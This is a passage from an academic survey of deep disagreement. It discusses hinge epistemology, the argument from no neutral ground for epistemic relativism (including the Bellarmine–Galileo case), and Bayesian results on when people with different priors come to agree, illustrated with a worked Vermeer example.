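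The weak point in this argument is the step from sharing many hinges to sharing some that bear on the dispute. Ruth and Paul agree about their hands, their language and everything in the room, but nothing they agree about favours an old world over a new one. Pritchard could reply that Ruth is barely intelligible, since she has to reject almost everything people ordinarily say about parents, schooldays and wars. But the creationist is intelligible, and the hinges he shares with a geologist don't guarantee that they share anything relevant to dating a rock.

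It is also unclear how rational the last step is, the change in the hinge itself. If changes in a person's other beliefs make it rational to give up a hinge, then hinges respond to reasons, and Pritchard has abandoned the claim that they don't, which is what makes them special. If not, reasons bring the person close to changing the hinge, and something else completes the change. Rodrigues and Silva class Pritchard's 2016 work with theories that put hinges beyond rational assessment, but his 2018 work with theories that don't. Johnson doubts that people change hinges gradually, and expects a sudden shift in their whole outlook, more like a conversion.

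### Whether a clash of hinges is a disagreement

Ranalli asks whether each theory of hinges allows two people to disagree about a hinge and, if so, whether there is a rational way to deal with the disagreement. As Rodrigues and Silva explain, he distinguishes three kinds of answer. A disagreement is *rationally resolvable* if there is one attitude that both people ought to take. It allows only a *rational response* if each person has the attitude they ought to have but the two still differ. It allows *rational persuasion* if one person can give the other an argument from premises that the other accepts.

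Moyal-Sharrock's reading has trouble explaining how people with clashing hinge commitments disagree at all. If two people see a glass falling and only one reaches for it, they have reacted differently, but they haven't disagreed. Ranalli considers a man who thinks that a secret organisation controls world events and a woman who thinks that no such organisation exists. They disagree about whether it exists, and this can't be described as a difference between an attitude for something and an attitude against it, because the man may hate the organisation.

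On Pritchard's reading, disagreement requires only opposed convictions, so Ruth and Paul can disagree. But if no attitude to a hinge is rational or irrational, there is no attitude that either of them ought to take, and none of the three kinds of answer is available. Ranalli adds that, on this theory, people would say strange things, such as that they are sure the Earth is millions of years old but have no rational grounds for thinking so. He imagines two friends, one from a fundamentalist commune and one from an atheist community, who have both read Pritchard and accept his theory. One is convinced that God created the Earth and the other that he didn't, and each admits to having no rational basis for their conviction. Ranalli thinks that both should give up their convictions.

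Johnson argues that holding on to a hinge isn't dogmatic, because people can only refuse to do what they are able to do, and nobody can lower their confidence in a hinge at will. For Johnson, being humble about a hinge means recognising that one holds it without grounds and standing by it openly, instead of pretending that it is up for revision. Wittgenstein criticised Moore for claiming to *know* that he had hands, and Johnson suggests that Moore's fault was presenting himself as able to prove it. The radical sceptic makes the opposite mistake by disowning commitments she plainly has.

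This defence works well for Paul, since he couldn't stop believing in the past if he tried. It is less convincing for the two friends. Each knows someone intelligent who manages without that friend's conviction, and people sometimes lose their faith or acquire one. They can't do so at will, but that doesn't show that the friends' convictions are as fixed as Paul's belief in the past.

Wright's reading gives more definite answers, provided that conflicting trust counts as disagreement. Ranalli has doubts about whether it does. Two football fans who both expect Real Madrid to win may hope for opposite results without disagreeing, and trust might be like hope in this respect. Rodrigues and Silva test the theory on a man from a remote island whose people forecast the weather by throwing a sacred stone and, when a forecast fails, blame the thrower for being out of tune with the gods. A storm strands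 a visitor there, the child of geographers, who trusts meteorological models. In Ranalli's similar case, about belief in spirits, he argues that each side may keep its trust after they meet, because they differ about so much else that neither has to regard the other as an equally good judge.

The case of the stone may change. The islander and the visitor could forecast each day's weather for a month and compare the results. If the stone's forecasts were poor and the islander kept blaming the throwers, his entitlement would be in doubt, because it requires him to consider contrary evidence fairly.

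Ranalli contrasts the spirits case with one that has a single right answer. A woman distrusts induction (reasoning from past cases to new ones), but only because she is a pessimist, and she still expects the sun to rise tomorrow. Since she relies on induction all the time, she ought to trust it, and so should the person she disagrees with. Ruth is in much the same position. If she looks for her keys where she remembers leaving them this morning, she relies on the past that she denies, and none of her inquiries depends on the world being five minutes old. On Wright's theory, then, she and Paul should both trust that the world is older than that.

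Harvey Siegel objects to the whole hinge account by saying that people can argue for hinges. Ranalli notes that philosophers have done so, as when Moore argued for an external world. Paul can also argue with Ruth without asking her to trust any record. She accepts that letters, diaries and tree rings exist now and agree with one another. An old world would explain why they agree, whereas on her view they began that way. Her theory includes the records, so the likelihood ratio is still 1, and Paul has to argue that a theory with so much built into it deserves a low prior. Ruth can answer that she sees no reason to prefer theories that explain more. Siegel therefore seems right that people can give reasons for hinges. But this doesn't show that the reasons will persuade someone with different standards, as Ranalli's third kind of answer requires.

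### Whether real disputes are about hinges

Pritchard thinks the main line of thought in *On Certainty* came from the theologian John Henry Newman, who conceded that religious belief has ungrounded commitments at its core but argued that all other belief does too, and so is no better off. If creationism is a hinge, the creationist can make the same reply to the geologist.

Johnson distinguishes *immediate* hinge disputes, about a hinge itself, from *mediate* ones, about something else that the parties see differently because their hinges differ. In a mediate dispute, one party may be able to persuade the other without challenging the hinge. In Johnson's example, Alex opposes abortion because she is certain that God implants a soul at conception, but Billie might still convince her that other considerations sometimes justify it. Johnson reads the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's well-known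 defence of abortion this way, since Thomson grants for the sake of argument that the fetus is a person from conception.

The dispute over the age of the Earth looks mediate. If the creationist's hinge is that the Bible is reliable, as The Philosophers' Magazine says, then he reaches the figure of 6,000 years by interpreting the text. Someone could give him reasons to read the "days" of Genesis as long periods, and many Christians who accept the Bible's authority also accept an old Earth. Even the Bible's reliability may not be a hinge for him. If he defends it by pointing to fulfilled prophecies, and would be troubled to learn that they were written after the events, then he believes it for reasons.

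The creationist is also much less isolated than Ruth. He trusts memory, archives and instruments for most purposes, and relies on written records to calculate that the earth is 6,000 years old. He rejects particular dating methods, so he and the geologist can discuss them. But if he says that God created the rocks already looking old, every measurement is what he would expect, and he answers the geologist exactly as Ruth answers Paul.

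Whether the Bible's reliability could be a hinge depends on how hinges are understood. Pritchard allows that it could be one for someone brought up to be completely certain of it. Coliva's limits on what counts as a hinge exclude it, and so do Wright's as Johnson describes them, although Ranalli, Rodrigues and Silva all apply Wright's theory to spirits and sacred stones. Rodrigues and Silva class the dispute over the age of the Earth as a deep disagreement that no evidence or argument seems able to settle. But they require a deep disagreement to be symmetrical, with the disputed belief or procedure acting as a hinge for everyone involved. The geologist doesn't need to hold any hinge about the Bible, since she may just think it is a poor source on rocks and be able to say why.

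Rodrigues and Silva judge the readings by whether they leave room for rational persuasion, since parliaments have to make decisions even when their members disagree deeply. Readings that put hinges beyond rational assessment tend to lead to pessimism about such persuasion. Rodrigues and Silva are moderately optimistic, and think people can make progress by paying close attention to each other's worldview, values and assumptions. Their example is a meat-eater who cares about animal welfare. He already accepts that causing animals unnecessary suffering is wrong, and when someone shows him that factory farming does so, he sees that his beliefs conflict. Their advice is good for arguing, but the meat-eater changes his mind because he and his opponent share the moral premise, so the example doesn't show that persuasion would work on someone who rejected it.

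Advice of this kind requires people to know which of their convictions are hinges, and Johnson admits that it is hard to say precisely whether a dispute concerns one. People can go wrong by offering reasons that have no bearing on why they hold a view, which they would keep even if all those reasons failed. They can also decide too early that their reasons have run out, and give up arguments that they could have won or learned from.

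## Circular justification and epistemic relativism

A creationist who tells a geologist that her beliefs also rest on ungrounded commitments is claiming only that his beliefs are no worse justified than hers. Epistemic relativists go further and hold that beliefs are justified only relative to a system of standards, and that no system is correct in itself. Their main argument starts from how hard it is to defend a standard to someone who doesn't share it.

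### The argument from no neutral ground

The argument is about epistemic principles, such as the principle that observation yields justified beliefs about the physical world. It has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Anyone who defends an epistemic principle has to use some epistemic principle to do it.
2. The most basic principles have nothing more basic behind them, so people can defend them only by relying on them.
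3. People with different basic principles can defend theirs in the same way.
4. So nobody can give a neutral defence of one system of principles against its rivals.
5. So no system is correct in itself, and a belief is justified only relative to some system.

Epistemic circularity means defending a source or method by relying on that same source or method. It can arise because a defence consists of reasons, and people need some principle to tell them what counts as a reason. For example, a gardener who trusts a new thermometer because it agreed with her old one all winter is assuming that the past is a guide to the future. If someone asks her why it should be, the natural answer is that it always has been, which relies on the same assumption. Perception raises the same problem. An optician can test a patient's eyes, but the patient has to use sight or hearing to learn the result.

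The third premise requires rivals whose basic principles really differ. In *Desacordos profundos (Parte 2)*, the Portuguese translation of their 2022 English survey, Ranalli and Lagewaard (2025) describe Marco, a creationist, and Marie, a secular humanist, who disagree about the age of the Earth much as Henry and Richard do. Marco could tell Marie that she must have reasoned wrongly somewhere, since the Earth is 10,000 years old. Marie could make the same argument from her own figure, and neither would have addressed the other's evidence.

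Kusch (2016), in *Epistemic relativism, scepticism, pluralism*, calls the fourth step "No-metajustification" and says that every form of epistemic relativism includes it. The reasoning behind it goes back to the ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics, who asked what justifies a standard. If the answer is another standard, the same question applies to that one, and so on without end. If the chain of answers returns to the original standard, it is circular, and if it stops, it stops at an unjustified standard. This is the problem of the criterion. The sceptics concluded that no standard is justified, and therefore that no belief is either.

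Relativists want to accept that standards can't be justified without concluding that beliefs can't be either. In the philosopher Howard Sankey's reconstruction, which Kusch discusses, relativists might say that beliefs can be justified by "operative" standards, which people use although they had no good reason to adopt them. On this view, all systems of standards are on a par because they equally lack justification. Markus Seidel, a critic of relativism, objects that if an unjustified standard can't justify anything, an operative standard can't either.

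Kusch doesn't defend Sankey's version and doubts that any modern relativist holds it. He suggests that relativists should instead treat the sceptics' result as a sign that philosophers have asked too much of justification. People plainly know many things, so if a demand for non-circular justification implies that they know nothing, philosophers should drop the demand and accept that people's standards are partly circular and depend on how they were brought up. But Kusch admits that non-relativists can also relax the demand. Some accept certain kinds of circular justification, some accept starting points that need no support, and reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable method produced it. A relativist would have to show that each of these theories works only in a relativist form, which Kusch calls a tall order, though not a hopeless one.

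### From "no neutral defence" to "no correct standard"

Suppose two walkers disagree about which of two birds sang first, and there is no recording or other witness. Neither can prove the point to the other, but one of them may well be right. Similarly, observation may be a good guide to the age of rocks and scripture a poor one, even if nobody can show this without relying on one or the other. The argument moves from what people can show, in its fourth step, to which standards are correct, in its fifth. Seidel makes this objection and adds that people might be justified in thinking that some standards are correct without knowing which ones.

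Relativists might get the further premise they need from Paul Boghossian, who argued against relativism in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). He grants that if there are facts about what justifies what, people ought to be able to reach justified beliefs about them, at least roughly, and he sees little interest in facts of this kind that nobody could discover. Kusch thinks relativists can use this concession. If nobody can be justified in believing that a standard is correct, then by Boghossian's reasoning there is probably no such fact.

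This argument works only if being justified in trusting a standard requires a defence that is neutral between it and its rivals. The premises leave open that a geologist is justified in trusting observation for reasons that a creationist would reject.

The lack of a neutral defence doesn't favour relativism over scepticism. Ranalli and Lagewaard describe three responses: neither Marco nor Marie is justified, both are justified relative to their own systems, or at most one system is correct. They also discuss a milder scepticism based on the number of rival views. Suppose Marco believes in creation, Marie believes in evolution, a third person thinks the world is a simulation, and a fourth thinks aliens made humanity. If one of them must be right, each view seems to have a probability of 0.25. But that follows only if all four views get the same prior, and the fact that people hold them doesn't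 give Marie a reason to weight them equally.

### Bellarmine and Galileo

The usual historical example is the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, a leading theologian in Rome, over whether the Earth moves around the Sun. Richard Rorty argued in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979) that Bellarmine's contemporaries had no settled "grid" that determined what sort of evidence was relevant to claims about the heavens. People today tend to call Bellarmine unscientific for bringing the Bible into astronomy because, in Rorty's view, they judge him by a grid that later thinkers established, on which scripture doesn't count as evidence.

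Boghossian disagrees. In Kusch's account of his reply, Boghossian attributes to Bellarmine a principle called "Revelation", which gives a person initial justification for believing certain propositions, including some about the heavens, if the Bible presents them as the revealed word of God. The relativist needs this principle to be basic, but Boghossian thinks it isn't. Bellarmine used his eyes to read the Bible, drew inferences from what he read and assumed that the text would be the same the next day, so Revelation depended on principles he shared with Galileo. Seidel adds that trusting the Bible and trusting the best physics books are both instances of a more general principle about the reliability of books.

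The point about reading is too weak to support Boghossian's argument. Bellarmine needed his eyes to find out what the Bible said, but it doesn't follow that they gave him his reason for believing it. A student also reads a proof with her eyes, but her eyesight doesn't justify its conclusion. Kusch suggests that Bellarmine might have first accepted Revelation because of standards he shared with everyone, then found further support for it in the Bible itself, and eventually held it as firmly as any basic principle.

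Bellarmine (1615) wrote his *Letter to Paolo A. Foscarini, on Galileo’s Claim in favor of Heliocentrism* on 12 April 1615, after Foscarini, a priest, sent him an essay on how to interpret the relevant passages of scripture. Bellarmine sees no danger in saying that a moving Earth "saves the appearances" (fits what astronomers observe) better than the older system of off-centre circles and circles upon circles. But he thinks it very dangerous to say that the Earth really moves. The Council of Trent had forbidden interpretations of scripture that went against the common view of the Church Fathers, and he says that the Fathers and the modern commentators all took the Sun to circle a motionless Earth.

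He then says that if someone truly demonstrated that the Earth goes round the Sun, one would have to take great care in explaining the passages that seem to contradict this, and conclude "that we do not understand them" rather than call a demonstrated truth false. He won't believe that such a demonstration exists until someone shows it to him, and he thinks one must keep to the traditional interpretation in case of doubt.

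Rorty's reading is hard to reconcile with this. Bellarmine accepts that a demonstration in astronomy would bear on the question, and would even justify giving up an interpretation that every commentator agreed on. He also argues from ordinary experience. A passenger on a ship sees the shore moving away and knows this is an illusion, but Bellarmine thinks nobody needs to make such a correction about the Sun, because people clearly experience the Earth as standing still. Galileo could answer this on its own terms by pointing out that people wouldn't feel a motion they all shared. Galileo was also a Catholic who believed the Bible was true, so the two did not have opposite views of scripture.

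The letter doesn't entirely support Boghossian either. Bellarmine never allows that a demonstration could show the Bible to be false. He says it would be heretical to deny that Abraham had two sons, even though this is hardly a religious doctrine, because the Holy Spirit said through the prophets and apostles that he did. On his view, astronomers could correct how people read the Bible, but nothing they discovered could count against its truth. This makes the Bible's truth look more like a basic commitment of his than a conclusion he drew from evidence about the book.

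The two men disagreed most clearly over evidence that falls short of proof. Bellarmine grants that the Copernican system fits the observations better, but he considers this only weak evidence that it is true, presumably because a false system could fit them too. This distinction between fit and truth predates him. *At the Roots of the 1616 Decree*, a commentary on the letter, notes that Copernicus's 1543 book appeared with an introduction by the theologian Andreas Osiander, who presented the moving Earth as a device for calculation. In Bayesian terms, Bellarmine had a low prior for the Earth's motion and gave good fit a likelihood ratio not much above 1. People can argue about such a ratio without relying on scripture, for example by asking how often systems that fit well have later turned out to be false. The value of his offer depends on what he would have accepted as a true demonstration,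 which he doesn't specify.

### Disputes over basic and derived principles

Lynch (2009), in *Epistemic circularity and epistemic disagreement*, counts a disagreement as deep only if each party can defend its principles only circularly, the parties share the same goals, such as having true beliefs, and they have no higher principle that would decide between their methods. The argument from no neutral ground would apply to such a dispute.

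Few real disputes clearly meet this definition. Bellarmine and Galileo both accepted demonstration. Ranalli (2020), in *Rationally Maintaining a Worldview*, remarks that a Christian and a naturalist may agree on principles as basic as the reliability of perception while disagreeing about less basic ones. Pritchard makes a related argument that hinges differ much less than they seem to.

Kusch offers a better candidate, a principle he calls "Mystical Perception". Under this principle, someone has initial justification for believing that God is telling him something if it seems to him that God is doing so, he is not already fully committed to atheism, and the circumstances are suitable. The philosopher William Alston defended the principle at book length, arguing that nobody can show that mystical perception is reliable without relying on it, and that the same is true of the senses. Seidel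 replies that both are forms of perception, so people who trust both and people who trust only the senses share a basic principle. But Kusch finds it unclear what perception would be without the features specific to either form.

Kusch seems right that a still more general principle would be too thin to provide useful common ground. The principle is that people have initial justification for believing whatever seems to them to be so in suitable circumstances. People who share it still have to decide which circumstances are suitable, and the mystic and the sceptic about mysticism disagree about exactly that.

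Many people in deep disagreements have never formulated or defended a principle. Barker (2023), in *Deep Disagreement, Epistemic Norms, and Epistemic Self-trust*, describes two colleagues who disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Connie grew up in a closed religious community and later took up conspiracy theories, and she favours explanations in which someone intended what happened. Tessa has no such preference and gives more weight to what most scientists say. On Barker's account, this is a deep disagreement if each is competently following her own norm, whether or not she knows she has one.

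Barker's definition covers more real disputes than Lynch's, but it makes relativism harder to infer from them. If Connie learned that her preference for intended explanations had often misled her about things she could check, her existing standards might give her reason to drop it. The argument for relativism from the lack of neutral ground requires disputes in which no such reason is available.

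Kusch doubts that a difference in basic principles is the right test. He finds it hard to name a basic principle on which the chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier disagreed, although historians have treated their dispute as a case for relativism. He would ask instead whether a compelling argument could move someone from one system to the other, or whether only a conversion could. This test is hard to apply, because people's failure to think of a compelling argument is only weak evidence that none exists.

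### Track records and tests

Alston also discussed whether a circular argument can justify its conclusion. Suppose a woman wants to know whether her eyes are reliable. She looks at the table, sees a cup, and notes that there is a cup there. She does the same with a door and a lamp, and after a hundred successes she concludes that her eyes are reliable. The argument relies on her eyes throughout, since she found out that there was a cup by looking, but its conclusion isn't one of its premises. Alston held that if her eyes are in fact reliable, she is justified in believing each premise, and so can be justified in believing the conclusion.

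But a fortune-teller could compile the same record for his crystal ball by consulting it twice about each question. Alston recognised that someone in doubt can't use an argument of this kind to decide which sources to trust. The woman was certain to get a perfect score whether or not her eyes were reliable, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and, by Bayes' rule, the score shouldn't change her confidence in them.

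A circular test is more informative if the method could fail it. A crystal ball would fail if it predicted on Monday that it would rain on Tuesday, then showed on Wednesday that Tuesday had been dry. Sight can similarly conflict with touch, as when a stick half under water looks bent but feels straight, and people have to explain the conflict. Alston thought sense perception had this more demanding kind of self-support, because the senses could have produced chaos but instead let people make successful predictions. He also claimed some self-support for mystical perception, however, so self-support doesn't automatically settle which of two sources is better.

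A stronger test uses results that both parties accept. Sankey proposes one for the poison oracle of the Azande, a people of Central Africa. The questioner decides whether a chicken's death will mean "yes" or "no", then asks a question and gives the chicken poison. Sankey suggests asking about matters that people can check independently, such as the next day's weather, and expects the oracle to do badly.

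Kusch objects that people with different systems may interpret such a test differently and disagree about how many trials to run or which errors matter most. The Azande also use the oracle to settle minor quarrels. Someone who feels slighted accuses a neighbour of witchcraft, the oracle confirms it, and the neighbour makes amends. The Azande may therefore judge the oracle reliable even if it is useless for predicting the weather.

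But an oracle can be good at ending quarrels even if it is wrong about who is a witch. If the Azande value it only for keeping the peace, they and Sankey have no disagreement about evidence. If they also believe that it tells them who is a witch, its failures over the weather are a reason to doubt it, unless they can explain why it should do better with witches, in which case the two sides would have to argue about that explanation.

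Common ground may also help without any experiment. *Incommensurability, Relativism, and the Epistemic Authority of Science* (2014) argues that dialectical arguments can give non-circular support, so incompatible frameworks need not lead to relativism. Such arguments usually start from what an opponent accepts, as Davson-Galle's do, so they don't require a neutral standpoint.

### Having a justification and being able to show it

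Another reply is that people can be justified in relying on their principles without defending them. Children learn a great deal by looking, although they couldn't defend the reliability of sight. Externalists explain this by holding that a person can be justified in a belief without knowing whether her evidence supports it. If observation is reliable, Marie's beliefs about rocks may be justified even if every defence of observation she can offer is circular.

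Sceptics about deep disagreement rely on a principle that contradicts this, Lynch's Challenge Principle. Under this principle, as Ranalli and Lagewaard report it, someone is justified in a fundamental commitment only if she can give a reason for it when another person openly challenges it. The principle is plausible as a rule for debate but has odd results as a condition on being justified. Marie would lose her justification when she met Marco, even though nothing about the rocks or her methods had changed.

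Matheson gives the more demanding reply that a fundamental principle is justified if it is true and also meets its own standard of justification. If Marie's principles meet both conditions and Marco's are false, she is justified and he isn't, however alike their defences sound. But Marco can use the same theory and say that his principles are the true ones. The theory explains what their justification depends on, but it doesn't help either of them find out who has it.

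Lynch accepts that externalism may answer the sceptic, but argues that it does not resolve the open conflict. *The Problem of Deep Disagreement* describes the externalist's view that such a conflict may be only an unfortunate failure of communication. In Melchior's terms, the dispute may be objectively resolvable but subjectively irresolvable. Lynch regards this as a practical problem for people who have to act together, which remains whether or not any standard is correct. This problem does not support relativism.

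### Whether relativism undermines itself

Relativists say that beliefs are justified only relative to a system, and critics ask whether this applies to relativism itself. If everyone is justified in accepting relativism whatever their system, then relativism has at least one exception. If relativism is justified only relative to some systems, then people whose standards count against it are justified in rejecting it. Relativists can accept this, but then they can't say that everyone who rejects relativism is unreasonable. Kusch agrees that relativists need an answer to this objection that doesn't come from the problem of the criterion. He is optimistic about finding one but doesn't give it.

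He does explain why relativists may use the argument from no neutral ground, even though it relies on the standard that circular defences don't count. The argument targets philosophers who believe in correct standards and also hold that anyone who is justified in a belief must be justified in believing that she is justified. Relativists can borrow this requirement and show that nobody meets it. But the argument then has no force against people who reject the requirement, such as externalists.

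Critics also ask why relativists should go on trusting their own standards. Boghossian and Pritchard share Feldman's worry about treating rival frameworks as equally legitimate, and argue that doing so leads to scepticism. Kusch replies that a relativist can take two perspectives. When she forms beliefs, she uses the standards she grew up with, and because they seem right to her, she has some justification for using them. She can also look at human societies as an observer and recognise that other standards would have seemed right if she had grown up elsewhere. Those other standards still don't seem right to her, so her own remain binding on her. David Wong defends a similar view about morality, which he traces to the Daoist thinker Zhuang Zhou in the fourth century BC. He suggests that seeing one's own morality as one of many can prepare one to learn from others.

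Kusch supports the first perspective with Boghossian's idea that people are "blindly" entitled to use the system they find themselves with. Like Wright's entitlement to a hinge, this entitlement lapses if they acquire a good reason for doubt. Ranalli and Lagewaard point out that sceptics may not object to a blind entitlement unless it has some connection with truth. Kusch's relativist has a harder task than Boghossian, because she must explain why it should matter that her standards seem right to her when she believes that different standards seem just as right to others and are equally valid.

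Relativism also makes some disagreements difficult to describe. Marco says that his belief about the Earth's age is justified, and Marie says that it isn't. If "justified" means "justified by the speaker's own system", both may be right, and Ranalli and Lagewaard, following Boghossian, conclude that Marco and Marie are only using the word differently. Kusch's relativist could say that Marie condemns Marco's belief by her own standards but, as an observer, accepts that it is justified by his. Kusch admits that these two verdicts don't cohere, but thinks it too strict to demand that they do.

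Relativism still has defenders. *Belief beyond reason*, for example, combines a radical version of it with the hinge account of deep disagreement. Even if Marie became a relativist, she would only have to concede that Marco is justified by his own standards. She could still think he is wrong about the age of the Earth, and neither of them would have gained any evidence about it.

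## When shared evidence brings different priors together

The arguments about circularity don't show how two people would respond to new evidence that they both accept. Probability theory gives an exact answer if each person has a prior and a likelihood ratio for every piece of evidence.

### A worked example

Clara and Hugo disagree about whether a painting is by Vermeer. Clara thinks the probability is 50 per cent and Hugo thinks it is 0.1 per cent. A dealer shows them the opinions of art historians who examined the painting independently, all favourable. Both accept that a favourable opinion is twice as probable if the painting is genuine as if it is a forgery. By Bayes' rule, each opinion therefore doubles their odds that the painting is genuine.

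Ten opinions multiply the odds by 1,024. Clara's odds rise from 1:1 to 1,024:1, a probability of 99.9 per cent. Hugo's rise from 1:999 to 1,024:999, a probability of 50.6 per cent. After 20 opinions, both probabilities are above 99.9 per cent.

Clara and Hugo move further apart before they come together. After five opinions Clara is at 97 per cent and Hugo at 3 per cent, a much wider gap than at the start, although both have moved in the same direction. Clara's odds stay 999 times Hugo's throughout, so their probabilities come close only when both sets of odds are very high. Someone who stopped watching after five opinions might conclude that the evidence was driving them apart.

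The table shows Hugo's probability if he changes one assumption and Clara changes nothing.

| Hugo's assumptions | At the start | After 10 opinions | After 20 opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 0.1%, ratio 2 | 0.1% | 50.6% | 99.9% |
| Prior exactly 0, ratio 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior 0.1%, ratio 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Prior 0.1%, ratio ½ | 0.1% | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a billion |

If Hugo starts at exactly zero, he stays there, because zero times any number is zero. He might give the historians' opinions a ratio of 1 because he thinks the dealer hides unfavourable ones, so he would see only praise whether or not the painting was genuine. He might give the opinions ½ because he thinks forgers copy the features that historians look for, so a forgery pleases them more often than a real Vermeer does.

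Only the zero prior is enough by itself to prevent convergence permanently. In the other two cases Hugo distrusts one source, and if they both trusted a chemical analysis of the paint, it could still bring them together. They would stay apart for good only if he distrusted every possible source in the same way.

People are rarely certain that a source is worthless, so suppose that Hugo gives only a 10 per cent probability to the dealer hiding unfavourable opinions, and that his doubts about the dealer don't depend on whether the painting is genuine. Suppose also that historians approve of 60 per cent of genuine paintings and 30 per cent of forgeries, which keeps the ratio at 2. An honest dealer would be very unlikely to get 20 favourable opinions in a row, even for a genuine painting, but a dishonest one would show only favourable opinions. Hugo therefore becomes almost certain that the dealer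 is hiding opinions, and his probability that the painting is genuine never reaches a quarter of one per cent. If the dealer then shows him one unfavourable opinion, Hugo has to give up his suspicion. That opinion is evidence against the painting, but all 20 favourable opinions now count too, and his probability that it is genuine jumps to 99.8 per cent.

### Theorems on merging opinions

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, gave a general version of the convergence result in 1954. According to *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016), he held that a Bayesian who gives the truth a probability above zero will eventually learn it if the evidence is informative about it. Two such people who see the same evidence will therefore end up agreeing, even if they start with very different priors.

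David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that people's opinions can merge in a stronger sense. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates their theorem with two people who have different priors about the bias of a coin and watch the same tosses. If they agree on which events have probability zero, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event, called the total variation distance, shrinks to zero.

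In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart set out conditions under which people with different priors can expect their opinions to merge. The two people must share evidence that keeps increasing and eventually settles every question at issue. Their priors must also satisfy a condition called absolute continuity. Clara's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Hugo's if she gives probability zero to everything that he gives probability zero. If all these conditions hold, Clara gives probability 1 to her opinions merging with Hugo's. For Hugo to expect the same, his prior must also be absolutely continuous with respect to hers.

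Absolute continuity is also close to a necessary condition, as both *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) and Nielsen and Stewart show. Nielsen and Stewart prove that when two people share evidence in this way but don't fully meet the condition, each expects that either their opinions will merge completely or the total variation distance between them will grow to its maximum of 1.

For example, suppose Hugo spreads his probability evenly over every possible bias of a coin, so that he gives probability zero to its being *exactly* fair. Clara gives a 30 per cent probability to its being exactly fair and spreads the other 70 per cent as Hugo does. Clara should then give a 70 per cent probability to merging with Hugo and a 30 per cent probability to polarizing. If the coin is fair, she will become almost certain that heads will come up exactly half the time in the long run, while Hugo will always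 give this probability zero. This does little harm in practice, since both will put the chance of heads on the next toss close to one half. Two people can therefore agree arbitrarily closely on the probability of everything they will observe in a finite time, while disagreeing completely about a question that only an infinite series of observations could settle.

*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, on its usual reading, describes one Bayesian forecaster's confidence that two sets of forecasts will converge. The theorem guarantees nothing if the world is one to which that forecaster gave probability zero.

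### Agreeing about the signals but not about their cause

Savage's result assumes that people know how probable each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Acemoglu and colleagues examine what happens when people are slightly unsure of these probabilities. In their simplest model, the world is in state A or state B, and two people watch a long public series of signals, each either *a* or *b*. In the standard version, both know that, say, 70 per cent of the signals will be *a* in state A and 30 per cent in state B, so they can work out which state they are in from a long enough series.

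Now suppose that Clara thinks the figure is very close to 70 per cent in state A and 30 per cent in state B, while Hugo thinks it is very close to 75 and 25 per cent. Both also allow a tiny probability that the signals have nothing to do with the state. If 70 per cent of a very long series are *a*, Clara becomes almost certain of state A. Hugo expected informative signals to be *a* about 75 or 25 per cent of the time, so he concludes that these are uninformative and returns to his prior. If the figure were 75 per cent instead, Hugo would learn the state and Clara would return to her prior. Both can foresee this, so each starts out nearly certain that he or she will learn the truth and the other won't. If their priors for state A were one third and two thirds, they would finish at least about a third apart whatever the signals were.

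Acemoglu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small amount of uncertainty can make agreement break down in every version of the standard model, though only some kinds of uncertainty do this. In their leading example, agreement breaks down if a person's probability falls slowly for frequencies far from the one they expect, as in a Pareto distribution, but survives if it falls as quickly as in a normal distribution. They also find that people's opinions may come close together and stay close for a long time before moving apart, so a long period of growing agreement doesn't show that the agreement will last.

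It can be reasonable to doubt what a signal means after seeing more of it. The paper gives the example of a university president deciding on a promotion. A department chair tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there by the candidate would impress her, and five would impress her more, but 2,000 would make her start to doubt the chair's claim. Hugo reacts similarly to the dealer's unanimous historians.

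People can satisfy Blackwell and Dubins's conditions, and so come to agree about future signals, while still disagreeing about the state that produces them. A creationist who says that God made the rocks already looking old would predict the same result from the next laboratory test as a geologist, but they would still disagree by billions of years about the age of the rock. Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, similarly shows that people who are unsure how biased public signals are, and differ about it, may go on disagreeing and even polarize despite having plenty of information in common.

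### Knowing each other's estimates

Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem concerns people with different evidence. *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology* (2026) gives its two conditions. Alice and Bob must have a common prior, meaning that they would give every claim the same probability if they had no private information. Their current estimates must also be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. If both conditions hold, their estimates are equal, even if they have never told each other their reasons.

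In the proof, Alice's information narrows the possibilities down to one of several sets, and Bob's does the same with a different division into sets. Let C be the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge between them. C is made up entirely of Alice's sets, and because her estimate is common knowledge, it is the same in each of them, say 30 per cent. Averaging over these sets, their common prior gives the claim a probability of 30 per cent, given that the truth lies in C. C is also made up entirely of Bob's sets, so by the same reasoning his estimate must also be 30 per cent.

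People who agree in this way may still have more to learn from each other. *The Quantum Agreement Theorem* (2025) points out that the estimate they agree on need not be the one they would reach by pooling their information. Suppose Alice sees one fair coin land, Bob sees another, and they want to know whether the coins match. Each gives this a probability of one half, and both know that, so neither has any reason to change. If they told each other what they saw, they would know the answer.

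Recent work weakens the theorem's assumptions. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) shows that large disagreements remain impossible even with a weaker form of common knowledge. It also covers people who know each other's estimates only roughly. If it is common knowledge that Alice's estimate is between 10 and 20 per cent and Bob's is between 60 and 70, they can't have a common prior. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) proves an agreement theorem without assuming a common prior, starting instead from a system of conditional probabilities that fit together. Any such theorem still has to connect the two people's probabilities somehow. If Clara and Hugo told each other their estimates before seeing any opinions, they would still be at 50 and 0.1 per cent.

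The theorem is therefore most useful for identifying the source of a disagreement. If two honest people who reason in this way know each other's estimates well and still differ, they must have started from different priors. The theorem does not imply that either prior is unreasonable.

### Moving apart on the same evidence

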